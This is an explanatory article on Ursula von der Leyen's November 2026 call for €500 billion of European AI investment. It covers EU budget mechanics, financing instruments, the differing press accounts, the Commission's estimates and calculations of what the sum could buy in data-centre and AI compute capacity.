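# Von der Leyen's call for €500 billion of AI investment and the plan to finance Europe's technological sovereignty

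## How does the EU raise money for technology?

On 13 November 2026, after an informal meeting of EU leaders in Dublin, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said Europe needs about €500 billion of investment in artificial intelligence (AI) and related technology. According to the Austrian magazine trend's *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026), she expects the money to come from private investors and the EU's next long-term budget, and she announced a proposal for financing technological sovereignty.

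The EU is a union of 27 countries with about 450 million people. It has a small budget of its own and little say over how national governments, banks and investors spend their money. Large EU sums for technology therefore usually combine money from several sources, and understanding the €500 billion figure requires knowing what those sources are.

### Sovereignty, compute and frontier models

In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen and Commissioner Jørgensen on the tech sovereignty package* (3 June 2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, defined technological sovereignty as Europe's ability to make its own choices and avoid dependence on "single dominant suppliers", especially those from countries that are not like-minded. She distinguished this from protectionism. She said Europe relies on non-EU providers for over 80% of its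 digital products, services and infrastructure, and spends around €264 billion a year on proprietary digital products and services from outside the EU.

The definition depends on having alternatives, so it allows for foreign suppliers. A hospital that runs American software would satisfy it if the hospital could move to another supplier at a bearable cost. Sovereignty is harder to distinguish from protectionism in public purchasing. The Abu Dhabi newspaper The National reported that, under the package Virkkunen presented that day, companies bidding for critical public contracts would have to ensure that their software and hardware are made in the EU. Virkkunen justified the requirement by saying that such contracts are a small part of the market, in fields like defence. An American cloud company that lost one might still consider the requirement protectionist.

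Compute is the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. Officials often measure it by the electricity that data centres can draw. According to The National, the EU had roughly 12 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2025, and the Commission expects around 28 by 2030 and wants 65 within a decade.

A frontier model is an AI model among the most capable in the world at a given time. It can lose that status within months as better models appear. In Dublin, von der Leyen named both more compute and Europe's own top models as uses for the €500 billion. Her emphasis had been different in September, when she told the European Parliament that Europe need not develop frontier technology itself to get the most value from it, according to *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026).

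### Who proposes and who decides

The Commission, the EU's executive, drafts laws and budgets and carries them out, but it cannot pass them. That power belongs to the Council of the EU, where ministers represent their national governments, and the European Parliament, whose members are elected by citizens. The two jointly adopt around 95% of EU laws, always starting from a Commission proposal, according to *The Council's role in EU decision-making*, by the Council of the EU. For the rest, the Council decides alone after consulting Parliament or obtaining its consent.

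The European Council, which is separate from the Council, brings together the heads of state or government of the member states, its own president (currently António Costa) and the president of the Commission. Article 15 of EUR-Lex's *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* (2016) gives it the task of setting the Union's general political direction and priorities, and bars it from exercising legislative functions. It normally decides by consensus. It has more influence over money than its lack of legislative power suggests, because the ministers who vote in the Council serve in governments headed by these national leaders.

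The Dublin meeting was a step further from a decision because it was informal, as the title of the European Council's *Informal meeting of heads of state or government* (2026) shows. At a regular meeting, the leaders adopt conclusions, which all of them accept and which can set a deadline for a legislative proposal. After an informal one, they usually issue a statement or declaration instead, as the European Council explains in its guide to these documents. Neither kind of text is a law, and neither releases any money. Nobody in Dublin became liable for any of the €500 billion, and Zhao, Zhang and Gao (2026), in *Dublin summits advance Europe's role in Ukraine talks, expose AI challenges*, judged that the questions over AI investment remained unresolved.

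Informal meetings can still prepare decisions. According to the EP Think Tank (2025), the European Parliament's research service, an informal meeting on defence and Ukraine in autumn 2025 prepared the ground for a formal one later in October. Costa called the formal meeting "decision time". The next occasion for decisions came soon after Dublin, at a special meeting on 26 and 27 November with the long-term budget for 2028–2034 on its agenda (European Council, 2026).

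If the Commission proposes a new technology fund, Parliament and the Council must first agree on the regulation that creates it, and they may change its size, purpose or rules on who can apply. The long-term budget must also have room for the fund. Each annual budget makes a year's share available, and only then can the Commission, or a partner such as a public bank, sign contracts with companies. Years can pass between the announcement and the first payment.

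### The long-term budget

The EU's long-term budget, officially the multiannual financial framework, caps spending in each broad policy area, usually for seven years. The current one covers 2021 to 2027. Parliament and the Council, on an equal footing, set each year's spending within those caps. Unlike a national budget, the framework cannot run a deficit, according to the European Parliament's *All you need to know about the EU's long-term budget*.

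The spending caps need a unanimous vote in the Council and the consent of a majority of all members of Parliament, who can reject the text but cannot amend it. A separate decision on where the revenue comes from also needs unanimity among the governments, and then ratification by every member state. Any one government can therefore block the spending or the revenue. Individual programmes need their own laws, and the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the next long-term budget* lists a first set of them alongside the proposals for the caps and the revenue.

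About two-thirds of the EU's revenue comes from national contributions, which rise with a country's gross national income (GNI), the total income of its residents and companies. The rest comes from customs duties, a small share of value added tax and a charge linked to non-recycled plastic waste.

The EU's budget is small. It comes to about 1% of the EU's gross national income, or €160–180 billion a year in the current period, which the European Parliament compares to the national budget of Denmark, a country of under six million people. Public spending in the member states was 49.4% of the EU's gross domestic product (GDP) of €18.88 trillion in 2025, according to Eurostat's *Euro area government deficit at 3.0% and EU at 3.1% of GDP* (2026). That is about €9.3 trillion, more than fifty times the EU's yearly budget. Von der Leyen's €500 billion would take up roughly three years of the EU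 budget, leaving nothing for farmers, poorer regions or research. The Commission has proposed a larger budget for 2028–2034, €1.76 trillion in 2025 prices according to the European Parliament's *Next long-term EU budget* (2026), but it too would have to cover everything the EU does.

Two features of the EU budget affect what a funding announcement means. The Commission and its agencies directly manage only 37% of the current budget and share the management of 56% with national authorities. EU accounts also separate commitments, the legal promises made in a given year, from payments, the cash that leaves the account. A programme can therefore commit its whole budget years before it pays out most of the cash.

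The EU has borrowed on a very large scale once, after the Covid-19 pandemic, when the member states let it raise up to €800 billion on the capital markets for a temporary recovery programme, NextGenerationEU. It must repay that debt by 2058, and the European Parliament estimates that capital and interest will cost around €20–30 billion a year from 2028. The borrowing let the EU spend more than its small budget allowed for a few years, but it leaves later budgets with less money for other things.

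### National money, the EIB Group and private capital

National governments can also support technology directly, for example by subsidising a chip factory or buying a stake in an AI company. Larger subsidies generally need the Commission's approval, because EU state aid rules are meant to stop governments from distorting competition within the single market. Governments also differ widely in what they can afford. According to Eurostat, Denmark had a budget surplus of 2.9% of GDP in 2025 and France had a deficit of 5.1%, while eleven countries had deficits at or above 3%, the reference value in the EU's fiscal rules. A plan that relies on national money will tend to favour companies in the countries that can spend more.

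The EIB Group consists of the European Investment Bank, which the member states own, and its subsidiary, the European Investment Fund. The bank raises most of its money by selling bonds to investors and lends it to companies and public bodies. The fund mainly helps smaller companies by giving guarantees to banks and investing in venture capital funds. Most of this lending does not pass through the EU budget, although the budget sometimes covers part of the risk.

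The largest pool of money is private capital, which comes from banks, insurers, pension funds, venture capital funds and technology companies' own profits. Virkkunen said in June that taxpayers "cannot foot this bill alone" and called urgently for private money in Europe's largest strategic projects. The National reported that the Commission was then counting on around €200 billion for the expansion of data centres by 2036, mostly from the private sector. EU institutions cannot order investors to take part, but they can try to attract them by making projects safer or more profitable.

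### Grants, loans, guarantees and equity

Public money can reach a company in four main forms. Take a firm that needs €10 million for a chip-design laboratory.

A **grant** is money that the recipient does not pay back. If the EU gives a firm €10 million to open a chip laboratory, the EU has spent €10 million whether or not the chips sell. Grants suit early research, where few lenders would expect to be repaid.

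A firm that takes a **loan** must repay it with interest. If a public bank lends the €10 million for five years at 3% a year, the firm pays €300,000 each year and the €10 million at the end, so the bank collects €11.5 million. The bank loses money only if the firm fails to pay. But a young company with no steady income may be unable to pay the yearly interest, even if its designs are good.

A **guarantee** is a promise to cover part of somebody else's loss. Here a commercial bank lends the €10 million and the EU promises to cover half of any loss. If the firm repays in full, the EU pays nothing. If the firm goes bankrupt and the bank recovers only €2 million, the loss is €8 million, of which the EU pays €4 million.

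**Equity** is a share in the ownership of a company. If a public fund pays €10 million for a tenth of a company and another firm later buys the whole company for €300 million, the fund receives €30 million. If the company fails, the fund probably gets nothing. Fast-growing technology companies rely heavily on equity because they owe no interest on it and have no repayment date. In June Virkkunen announced consultations with the member states, the EIB Group and other financial institutions on building "a European equity capacity at scale". The Commission took up that idea on 25 November, when it proposed the Sovereign Tech Equity Fund.

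### Mobilised investment and public spending

When the Commission announces a large sum for technology, the figure is often mobilised investment, which means all the public and private money that counts towards a programme's target. This total is larger than the public spending alone, sometimes many times larger.

A €100 million data centre might receive a €10 million grant from the EU budget, another €10 million grant from a national government, a €30 million loan from the European Investment Bank and €50 million from private investors. A press release could truthfully say that the programme had mobilised €100 million. It could also truthfully say that public bodies provided €50 million, that €20 million of this was grants, or that the EU budget paid €10 million. Guarantees can widen the gap between the total and the public money spent. If the EU guarantees a €50 million bank loan and sets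 aside €5 million against possible losses, the entire loan may count as mobilised although no public money has been paid out. Officials call the ratio of the total to the public money behind it the multiplier, and its value depends heavily on which public money they include.

The total also doesn't measure how much extra investment the public money brought in. If the private investors would have spent €40 million on a smaller data centre anyway, public support added only €10 million, but the total still includes their full €50 million.

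Von der Leyen said in Dublin that the EU was planning seven AI gigafactories, which are very large computing centres for advanced AI, and expected to mobilise around €30 billion for them, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). That is a little over €4 billion for each centre, but the figure does not separate public money from private. The €500 billion also combines the two, since von der Leyen expects it to come from private investors as well as the EU budget.

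## What did von der Leyen say in Dublin?

Von der Leyen gave the €500 billion figure at a joint press conference with Costa after the leaders had met. The news agencies agree on the amount but differ on what it would pay for. Their accounts range from computing capacity alone to technological sovereignty as a whole, which could include cloud services and software of every kind. The same sum would go much further if it only had to cover computing capacity.

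### The meeting

Costa (2026), in *Informal meeting of Heads of State or Government of 13 November 2026*, invited the leaders on 3 November to discuss AI. AI had never before had its own agenda item at an EU summit, according to B.T.'s *Von der Leyen* (2026), a report by the Danish news agency Ritzau. A steering note for the meeting listed computing, cloud services, chips, software and advanced models as areas where Europe relies on overseas providers, according to EconoTimes' *EU Leaders Debate Funding to Build Europe's AI Capacity in Dublin* (2026).

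Carolan (2026) wrote in *Europe's AI Future and Security Challenges Take Center Stage at Dublin Summit* that more than 50 leaders were due in Dublin on the Thursday for the European Political Community, a wider forum whose summit was to focus on security. By Friday morning, a diplomatic row over Ukraine was already overshadowing the AI talks, according to Euronews' *Conflito diplomático com a Ucrânia ofusca a primeira cimeira sobre IA* (2026). That afternoon, the leaders at the AI talks agreed on a European team for peace negotiations.

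Two guests, Arthur Mensch and Geoffrey Hinton, spoke about AI. Mensch is the chief executive of Mistral AI, a Paris company that *trend* describes as Europe's largest in AI. Hinton, a former Google researcher and Nobel laureate in physics, is one of the main figures behind modern AI and warns of its dangers. The discussion with them covered how Europe could build its own AI industry and how to make sure that companies develop the technology responsibly, according to Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026). The leaders heard the case for investment partly from Mensch, whose company stands to gain from public support for European models, though this doesn't make the case wrong.

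Costa, who chaired the meeting, gave his own summary at the press conference, not formal conclusions adopted by the leaders. The fullest report is *AB yapay zekada teknolojik bağımsızlığın yolunu arıyor* by Anadolu, the Turkish state news agency. Costa said Europe had to become a leading and independent player in the critical parts of the AI value chain, which runs from chips and data centres to models and the products built on them. He said it needed public and private investment to develop its own competitive models, and substantial extra financing to catch up with its rivals. Neither Anadolu nor Xinhua reports that Costa gave a figure for this, so the €500 billion appears to be the Commission's figure and not one the leaders endorsed.

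Costa expected the next long-term budget to play a decisive role, together with the European Competitiveness Fund, which the Commission has proposed within that budget for industry and technology. He also said that the public would not trust AI without clear oversight, and that no AI strategy could succeed without that trust. The Irish prime minister, Micheál Martin, who hosted the meeting, said Europe was well placed to write the necessary regulation. The leaders are due to discuss AI again on 5 February 2027, and Costa wants AI's effects on society to be a central theme of the EU's Social Summit later that year.

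### What the €500 billion is for

Four reports of the press conference describe the purpose of the money differently.

| Report | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| B.T. (Ritzau) | At least €500 billion | Compute, so that European start-ups can build advanced AI models |
| trend (Austrian agency APA) | €500 billion | More compute and Europe's own top models, given as examples |
| Anadolu | At least €500 billion | Technological independence in AI |
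| Xinhua | At least €500 billion | Broader technological sovereignty |

The German agency dpa also links the figure to compute and top models, but its report adds no independent evidence. The opening of dpa-AFX's *Von der Leyen* (2026) matches the APA text almost word for word, so the two agencies evidently share a source.

Ritzau and Anadolu are more useful because both quote the key sentence directly, though in translation. In Anadolu's version, von der Leyen said that the AI goals she had discussed required huge investment, at least €500 billion by the Commission's estimates. Ritzau's version is nearly identical, but it begins "It will require massive investments", with no explanation of what "it" refers to. The sentence doesn't list what the money would buy, and each agency filled that in from the rest of her remarks.

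In Anadolu's account, von der Leyen described the 19 AI factories, public sites where researchers and start-ups can use supercomputers, and the seven planned gigafactories. She said that more compute was key to developing European AI models, then gave the €500 billion figure. Shortly afterwards, she said Europe had to close the gap in large investments in chips, compute and the most advanced models. Ritzau similarly quotes her as saying that big investment in microchips and compute was what was missing now.

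The evidence therefore best supports reading the €500 billion as money for AI, mainly for chips, compute and models. Xinhua's version is probably too broad, because von der Leyen spoke of her goals for AI, not for all digital technology. A version limited to compute is too narrow, because it leaves out models. APA's version comes closest, because the German word *etwa* ("for instance") marks the two uses APA lists as examples, which leaves room for chips.

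It is not entirely clear what von der Leyen meant by "the goals". Earlier in the press conference she had named three priorities for AI: rapid and widespread use, stronger technological capacity and independence, and clear rules that create trust. If she meant all three, the €500 billion would also have to cover the cost of bringing AI into ordinary companies, such as new software, sensors and staff training. This is less likely if Anadolu kept her remarks in order, because the sentence comes straight after the passage on compute.

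APA's report omits the words "at least", which make von der Leyen's figure a minimum. A later, higher estimate would therefore not contradict what she said in Dublin.

None of the four reports gives the period over which Europe would invest the money or the share that would be public, so taxpayers can't work out from von der Leyen's statement what she was asking of them. The €500 billion would come to €125 billion a year over the four years from 2027 to 2030, or about €71 billion a year over the seven years of the next long-term budget. Public bodies would need to find €50 billion if they paid a tenth of the total, and €250 billion if they paid half.

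The €500 billion figure is also a statement of need. EconoTimes' *Von der Leyen Cites at Least €500 Billion Computing Investment Need* (2026) described it that way the next day and noted that the EU had not adopted it as a funding goal. Later coverage was less careful. By 30 November, the headline of NewsIreland.EU's *EU launches €500bn AI push as Dublin defends US tech* (2026) presented the estimate as something the EU was launching, which readers could easily take to mean that the money was on its way.

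### The sources of money and the promised proposal

Von der Leyen said that to attract private money, the EU needed to complete the Savings and Investments Union, its plan to help savings flow into companies across national borders. She also said that the Commission had set up the Scaleup Europe Fund because many young European companies could not find the support they needed to grow. She called the fund a success, according to Ritzau. Her complaint in Dublin was about the shortage of the much larger sums that chips and data centres require.

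She said only that her other funding source, the next long-term budget, should reflect the goal. Money from that budget cannot reach any project before 2028, so any investment in 2027 would have to come from private investors or existing programmes.

The reports mention neither national budgets nor new joint EU borrowing as a source of the money. Von der Leyen may not have meant to rule them out. But if the next EU budget and private investors are the only sources, investors will have to provide whatever the budget doesn't.

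Von der Leyen said she saw a shared will among the leaders to finance technological sovereignty and would present an ambitious proposal for doing so. Xinhua and Anadolu both report that she would present it "at the next meeting", while trend gives no date.

"The next meeting" most naturally means the summit of 26 and 27 November, though it could also mean the leaders' next discussion of AI, on 5 February. The Commission proposed the Sovereign Tech Equity Fund on 25 November, the day before the summit, which supports the November reading. The proposal came less than two weeks after the promise, so the Commission must have been preparing the fund before Dublin. The consultations that Virkkunen announced in June also suggest this.

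### The work on five sectors

Von der Leyen also announced work on using AI in industry. The discussion was meant to gather the leaders' views on where to use AI. According to B.T., they backed the Commission's plan to develop "visions" for five sectors in which Europe could benefit from AI, with the first due in two weeks. Anadolu reports that the sectors are those where AI can create the most value, and that the first part of the work was to include concrete steps. Neither outlet names the five sectors.

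She argued for this work on the grounds that European manufacturers hold large amounts of high-quality data that Europe's competitors want, such as records of how machines run and when they fail. Companies can use this data to build AI tools for particular tasks, which she described as taking AI "from the screen to the real world".

She supported the argument by saying that 37% of companies across the EU, and 66% in Finland, already use AI. Ritzau then quotes her as saying "that is more than double the US", but it isn't obvious which figure she meant. The American share would be below 19% if she meant the EU average, but could be just under 33%, close to the European share, if she meant Finland's. The second reading fits better with her remark to French employers in August, reported by The National, that European businesses were adopting AI "at a similar pace to their American competitors".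 It would mean that Europe is roughly level with the United States in using AI, and well ahead only in its best-performing countries.

Two weeks after the Dublin meeting was 27 November. On 30 November, NewsIreland.EU reported that the Commission had received a "blueprint" for closing the AI gap with the United States and China. This may not be the document von der Leyen promised, because she had announced work by the Commission, and somebody else presented the blueprint to it.

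### Dublin and the State of the Union speech

Two months before Dublin, in her annual State of the Union speech to the European Parliament on 16 September, von der Leyen said that Europe did not need to develop frontier technology itself. That is hard to reconcile with her call in Dublin for large investments in Europe's own top models. Either she changed her mind in the autumn or the two statements are about different things.

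There is a good case that the September claim and the Dublin statement are about different things. The September claim concerns economic value, which comes mostly from using AI. A carmaker saves the same amount of money whether it uses an American or a European model to find faulty welds. The Dublin statement was also about independence. If the American supplier doubles its price, or the US government restricts exports, the carmaker needs another supplier. A European model could be worth paying for as a fallback even if it adds little value in a normal year, so someone can believe both statements without contradiction.

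Much of the spending would also make sense under the September view. Models need compute every time somebody uses them, not only during training. If thousands of European factories adopt AI, they will need data centres, whether the model comes from Paris or San Francisco. The work on five sectors also continues the September line, as does her decision to put widespread use first among her priorities in Dublin. In her August speech, she similarly said that Europe had the industry, the researchers and the data, and now had to turn them into an economic advantage.

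The insurance argument is harder to apply to models, because it supports having a European alternative but not necessarily one among the best in the world. For finding faulty welds, a model a year behind the frontier would probably be good enough. Training a frontier model costs far more, and the developer has to keep spending to stay there. If Europe can get most of the value without a frontier model, the case for paying for one has to rest on the remaining value or on security.

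In Dublin, von der Leyen seems to have meant start-ups that build frontier models. APA reports "top models" and Anadolu "the most advanced" ones, and both phrases are hard to read any other way. Ritzau reports only "advanced" models, which might mean specialised industrial models trained on manufacturers' data rather than rivals to the leading American and Chinese systems. That reading would remove most of the tension, but it doesn't fit the other two reports well.

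The two positions are compatible in principle but lead to different budgets. Under the September position, Europe would spend first on adoption and the data centres it requires, and would treat its own frontier models as optional. In Dublin, von der Leyen listed those models among the large investments Europe was missing. How far her position moved depends on how much of the €500 billion is meant for training top models and how much for computing capacity that ordinary companies would use. None of the reports of the press conference gives that split.

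## Where does the figure of €500 billion come from, and is it the right size?

The €500 billion figure comes from a Commission estimate that appears to be unpublished. Anadolu quotes von der Leyen as referring to "our estimates", and trend describes them as new. The reports from Dublin give no breakdown or method. But in June the Commission published a set of technology investment needs that add up to a similar amount.

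Without a breakdown, nobody outside the Commission can check whether the total counts some costs twice. A gigafactory needs AI chips, for example, so its cost could appear under both chips and compute. It is also unclear whose investment counts. If Microsoft builds a data centre near Frankfurt, Europe gains computing capacity but remains dependent on an American company. The total is much easier to reach if such projects are included. The €500 billion might also include money that companies already plan to spend.

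NewsIreland.EU paraphrases von der Leyen as saying that most of the money would be private and that its uses would include mining rare minerals for chips, building computing technology and supplying energy. The outlet doesn't date her remarks, and the agency reports from Dublin mention neither mining nor energy. Energy could only be a small part of the total, because the Commission puts Europe's energy investment gap at €400 billion a year.

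### The estimates of June 2026

The closest published figures are in the European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026), the policy paper that introduced the June package. Agence Europe's *€320 billion needed over 10 years to strengthen EU's autonomy*, a news report on a draft of the package, gives the end date for semiconductors and the figure for energy.

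| Purpose | Investment needed | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors | €120 billion | By 2035 |
| Data centres | About €200 billion, mostly private | By 2036 |
| Cloud and AI initiatives, AI factories and gigafactories | €100 billion | Not stated |
| Open-source software | €2 billion | Seven years |
| AI and digital tools in the energy system | About €20 billion | Not stated |

The June list adds up to about €442 billion, and von der Leyen's figure could be an updated version of that total. The list has no separate line for frontier models, which she named in Dublin, and adding roughly €60 billion for them would bring the total to €500 billion. This is only a guess, since the Commission may have started from scratch. If it is right, the €500 billion covers about ten years, and Europe would need to invest about €50 billion a year.

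The June figures are mostly targets for mobilised investment, as Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) points out, and actual investment can fall short of what is announced. The EU's first Chips Act led to about €80 billion in announced public and private commitments, but according to the European Commission, companies and governments are carrying out only about €52 billion of that. The new €120 billion for chips also has to reverse a decline in Europe's share of world manufacturing capacity. In its *Brussels Economic Monitor* (2026), WKO, the Austrian chamber of commerce, expects that share to fall to 8% by 2030, from around 10% in 2013. The Commission wants to double the EU's share of the world semiconductor market to 20% by the same year, The National reported.

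The €200 billion estimate for data centres, which accompanied the goal of reaching 65 gigawatts within a decade, is the best documented. The Commission's policy paper cites the *Impact Assessment Report* (European Commission, 2026) on the Cloud and AI Development Act, the part of the package that deals with data centres. That assessment draws partly on the *Study on Cloud and AI Development in the EU* (European Commission, 2026), in which six consultancies and research groups measured existing capacity and estimated future demand.

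The Regulatory Scrutiny Board also checked the assessment internally. Its opinion, *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), was positive, but it was the board's third on the assessment, which suggests that earlier drafts did not satisfy it. Nobody has been able to examine the €500 billion figure in this way.

The 65-gigawatt goal goes well beyond the Commission's 2025 promise to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. Tripling the 2025 capacity of 12 gigawatts would bring it to 36 gigawatts by about 2032. The Commission now expects around 28 gigawatts by 2030, so Europe would have to add another 37 gigawatts in roughly six years to reach the new goal.

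### The envoy's blueprint and Europe's share of world compute

Jim Hagemann Snabe, a former chairman of Siemens and the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, presented a second set of targets on 30 November. He had planned to deliver a report in March 2027 but released a "blueprint" early because AI was advancing so quickly. According to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026), the blueprint proposes ten initiatives, each with a goal for 2030 and steps to take within 12 months.

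The blueprint focuses on six sectors: health, transport, agri-food, defence and space, advanced manufacturing, and robotics. Snabe chose them as the areas where AI could benefit Europe most. B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026) reports that he also recommended a European design house for chips, and European language and industrial models for research and cybersecurity.

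His main recommendation on compute is to raise Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity from under 5% to 15% by 2030. This is still only a recommendation, which the Commission says it will review, although NewsIreland.EU describes it as a target the EU has set. Neither EUbusiness nor B.T. reports what it would cost.

The same number had appeared in September, in a strategy by the economist Philippe Aghion, the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager and others. They too wanted Europe to go from about 5% to 15% by 2030, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one year*. A Paris think tank, the Groupe d'études géopolitiques (2025), had earlier considered a target of 16%, to match Europe's share of the world economy.

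The Groupe d'études géopolitiques put Europe's share at 4% in February 2025. Wu, in *Europe's AI infrastructure*, gives roughly 5% for the EU and close to 75% for the United States. On current trends, Europe's share will be no higher by the end of the decade. *Compute Forecast*, a set of projections to 2031, puts it at 3–5%, with about 70% in the United States and 15% in China.

To triple its share, Europe would have to much more than triple its capacity, because the rest of the world is building too. In *Sovereign AI* (2026), Schaubroeck of the consultancy McKinsey presented a forecast that world demand for data centres will rise from 82 gigawatts in 2025 to about 220 in 2030. Raising Europe's share from 5% to 15% over that period would mean going from about 4 gigawatts to 33, roughly eight times as much. These totals include ordinary data centres, so the multiple for AI will be higher if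 AI capacity grows faster than the rest.

The EU's 12 gigawatts are already about 15% of that 82-gigawatt total, so Europe has roughly its fair share of data centres. It has a far smaller share of the AI chips that go into some of them, so its shortage is mainly of AI compute.

The McKinsey forecast also shows the weakness of a target in gigawatts. Reaching 28 gigawatts by 2030 would more than double the EU's capacity, but its share of the world total would fall from 15% to 13%. RAND Europe (2025), the European arm of an American research institute, advised the Commission to set its compute targets as a percentage of the world total.

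### How much capacity would €500 billion buy?

A rough calculation needs only one formula:

investment = added gigawatts × cost per gigawatt

The cost of a data centre depends on whether it includes the chips. Filling one with AI chips costs several times more than the building, power supply and cooling.

The Commission's goal requires going from 12 to 65 gigawatts, an increase of 53. Spread over that increase, its €200 billion comes to about €3.8 billion per gigawatt. That is too little to include AI chips, so it is best treated as a price for buildings and power alone. At that price, €500 billion would buy about 130 gigawatts, two and a half times the increase the goal requires.

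This is almost certainly too optimistic. The €200 billion may cover only part of the cost of reaching 65 gigawatts, for example by leaving out investment that companies would make anyway. Implement Consulting Group's *Clearing the cloud* (2025) estimates that Europe needs €400 billion for data centre capacity alone towards 2030. Tripling EU capacity would add 24 gigawatts, so if the €400 billion is the price of tripling, each gigawatt costs about €17 billion. That is more than four times the Commission's implied price, although the consultancy's estimate may include some of the servers. At €17 billion per gigawatt, €500 billion would buy about 30 gigawatts.

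The Groupe d'études géopolitiques estimated that 5–6 gigawatts of AI capacity in France would cost €200–250 billion, or about €40 billion per gigawatt. That is ten times the Commission's implied price, so it very probably includes the chips. At €40 billion per gigawatt, €500 billion would buy 12.5 gigawatts.

| Basis for the price | Cost per gigawatt | Capacity for €500 billion | Share of the 53 gigawatts needed |
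|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | €3.8 billion | About 130 gigawatts | 250% |
| Implement Consulting Group | €17 billion | 30 gigawatts | 57% |
| Groupe d'études géopolitiques | €40 billion | 12.5 gigawatts | 24% |

The planned gigafactories provide a check on the highest price, €40 billion per gigawatt. The €30 billion expected for the seven comes to €4.3 billion each, and each must match the performance of at least 75,000 advanced AI chips. If each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, a gigafactory would need 110–150 megawatts and cost roughly €29–38 billion per gigawatt. The power draw is an assumption, and fewer chips could deliver the same performance if they were newer models, but the result is close enough to €40 billion to make that price believable.

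At €40 billion per gigawatt, filling all 53 gigawatts with AI chips would cost about €2.1 trillion. The Commission's goal doesn't require this, because many data centres will still run email, payroll and video. With ordinary capacity at the Commission's price, €500 billion would pay for the full 53 gigawatts if only about 8 were for AI. If the €120 billion for semiconductors came out of the same total, the AI part would fall to about 5 gigawatts, with nothing left for developing models.

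Snabe's target of 15% of the world's AI compute is harder to reach. The Groupe d'études géopolitiques equated 16% in 2030 with 20 gigawatts, so 15% would be about 19. Europe probably has less than 4 gigawatts of AI capacity now (5% of the 82-gigawatt total for all data centres). It would have to add at least 15 gigawatts, which would cost about €600 billion, more than von der Leyen's figure. The estimate of world capacity used in this calculation dates from February 2025, so if other countries have since raised their plans, reaching 15% will cost more.

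The price per gigawatt could also change. Better chips do more work for the same electricity, so a gigawatt in 2030 will provide more computing than one does today. The buildings last for decades, but operators replace AI chips every few years, so a ten-year programme would have to buy some of its chips twice.

### The sum per year and the spending of rivals

The table compares the annual burden with the EU's output for three possible periods.

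| Period | Investment per year | Share of EU output in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Four years | €125 billion | 0.66% |
| Seven years | €71 billion | 0.38% |
| Ten years | €50 billion | 0.26% |

Europe's economy could bear any of these amounts. Even the largest is less than half of the €264 billion a year that Europe already spends on proprietary digital products and services from outside the EU. Europe could not simply redirect that money, since its companies would still need software, but the comparison gives an idea of the scale.

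The €500 billion looks small compared with American spending. WKO reports that the United States is on track to spend roughly five times as much as Europe on building data centres by 2030. The Commission expects the EU to add 16 gigawatts of data centre capacity between 2025 and 2030. At €17 billion per gigawatt, this would cost about €270 billion, which would put American spending at around €1.3 trillion. If Europe spent €500 billion on top of that on data centres in the same years, its total would be a little under 60% of the American level. The money would close much less of the gap if it were spread over ten years or shared with chip factories and model developers.

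China is easier to compare by capacity than by spending, because Chinese companies pay different prices for construction, electricity and chips. *Compute Forecast* projects that China will have 15% of world AI compute at the end of the decade, the same share that Snabe proposes for Europe and about a fifth of the American total. At the French price, China's share would cost about €750 billion, 50% more than von der Leyen's figure.

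### Is matching rivals the right yardstick?

These comparisons rest on the assumption that Europe should measure itself against what others spend. Several critics of EU policy reject that, and Snabe partly agrees with them. "The winner will not be the region with the most powerful AI," he wrote, but the society that is best at putting AI to work responsibly. He thinks Europe is far behind the United States and China in developing AI but can still gain a great deal from using it if it speeds up within 12 to 18 months. Implement Consulting Group likewise estimates that AI adoption has more potential value (€1.2 trillion) than AI innovation (€450 billion).

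The think tank interface argues that the EU is planning gigafactories on the assumption that a shortage of compute is the main reason Europe has lagged in AI, and is paying too little attention to who would use them. If Europe has only a handful of developers trying to train frontier models, much of the expensive hardware in a gigafactory built for that purpose could stand idle and lose value.

RAND Europe proposes a different goal, which it calls "strategic indispensability". The EU would build infrastructure important enough to AI that it could bargain for continued access to foreign compute and models, instead of trying to be sovereign at every stage from chips to applications. Aghion, Vestager and their colleagues similarly want willing member states to use the strong positions Europe already holds. Their main example is ASML, the Dutch maker of the lithography machines that print circuits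 onto chips. Using an existing advantage costs much less than building 15% of the world's AI compute.

The European Commission has several reasons for wanting to invest, and few of them require Europe to match anyone else's spending. In its June policy paper, it warned that other governments increasingly use export controls, sanctions and dependencies as weapons. It was also concerned about foreign access to European data and reliance on a few suppliers. European providers' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022, and three American companies now hold over 70%. The Commission also argued that a shortage of data centres makes it harder for Europeans to adopt AI, especially for services that need very fast responses.

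A hospital that uses AI to read scans needs enough computing capacity under European control to keep reading them if foreign services are cut off. The amount depends on the number of scans, not on how many chips American companies install in Texas. The need for fast responses is an even weaker reason to match rivals or insist on European ownership, since an American-owned data centre in Frankfurt can respond as quickly as a European one next door.

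Rivals' spending does matter for frontier models. If American developers spend ten times more on training, a European competitor will probably have to spend more too. Recent restrictions strengthen the case for Europe having its own frontier models. NewsIreland.EU reports that President Trump has limited foreign access to advanced models and that China has proposed export controls. Von der Leyen warned that if Europe had to rely on foreign AI, its progress would be "at the mercy of others".

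Bargaining power also depends partly on relative size. *Compute Forecast* argues that a company or country would hesitate to cut off a continent with half of the world's compute. That is probably true, but nobody is proposing that Europe should have half. At 15%, the deterrent would be much weaker, and ASML's machines might well matter more in a negotiation.

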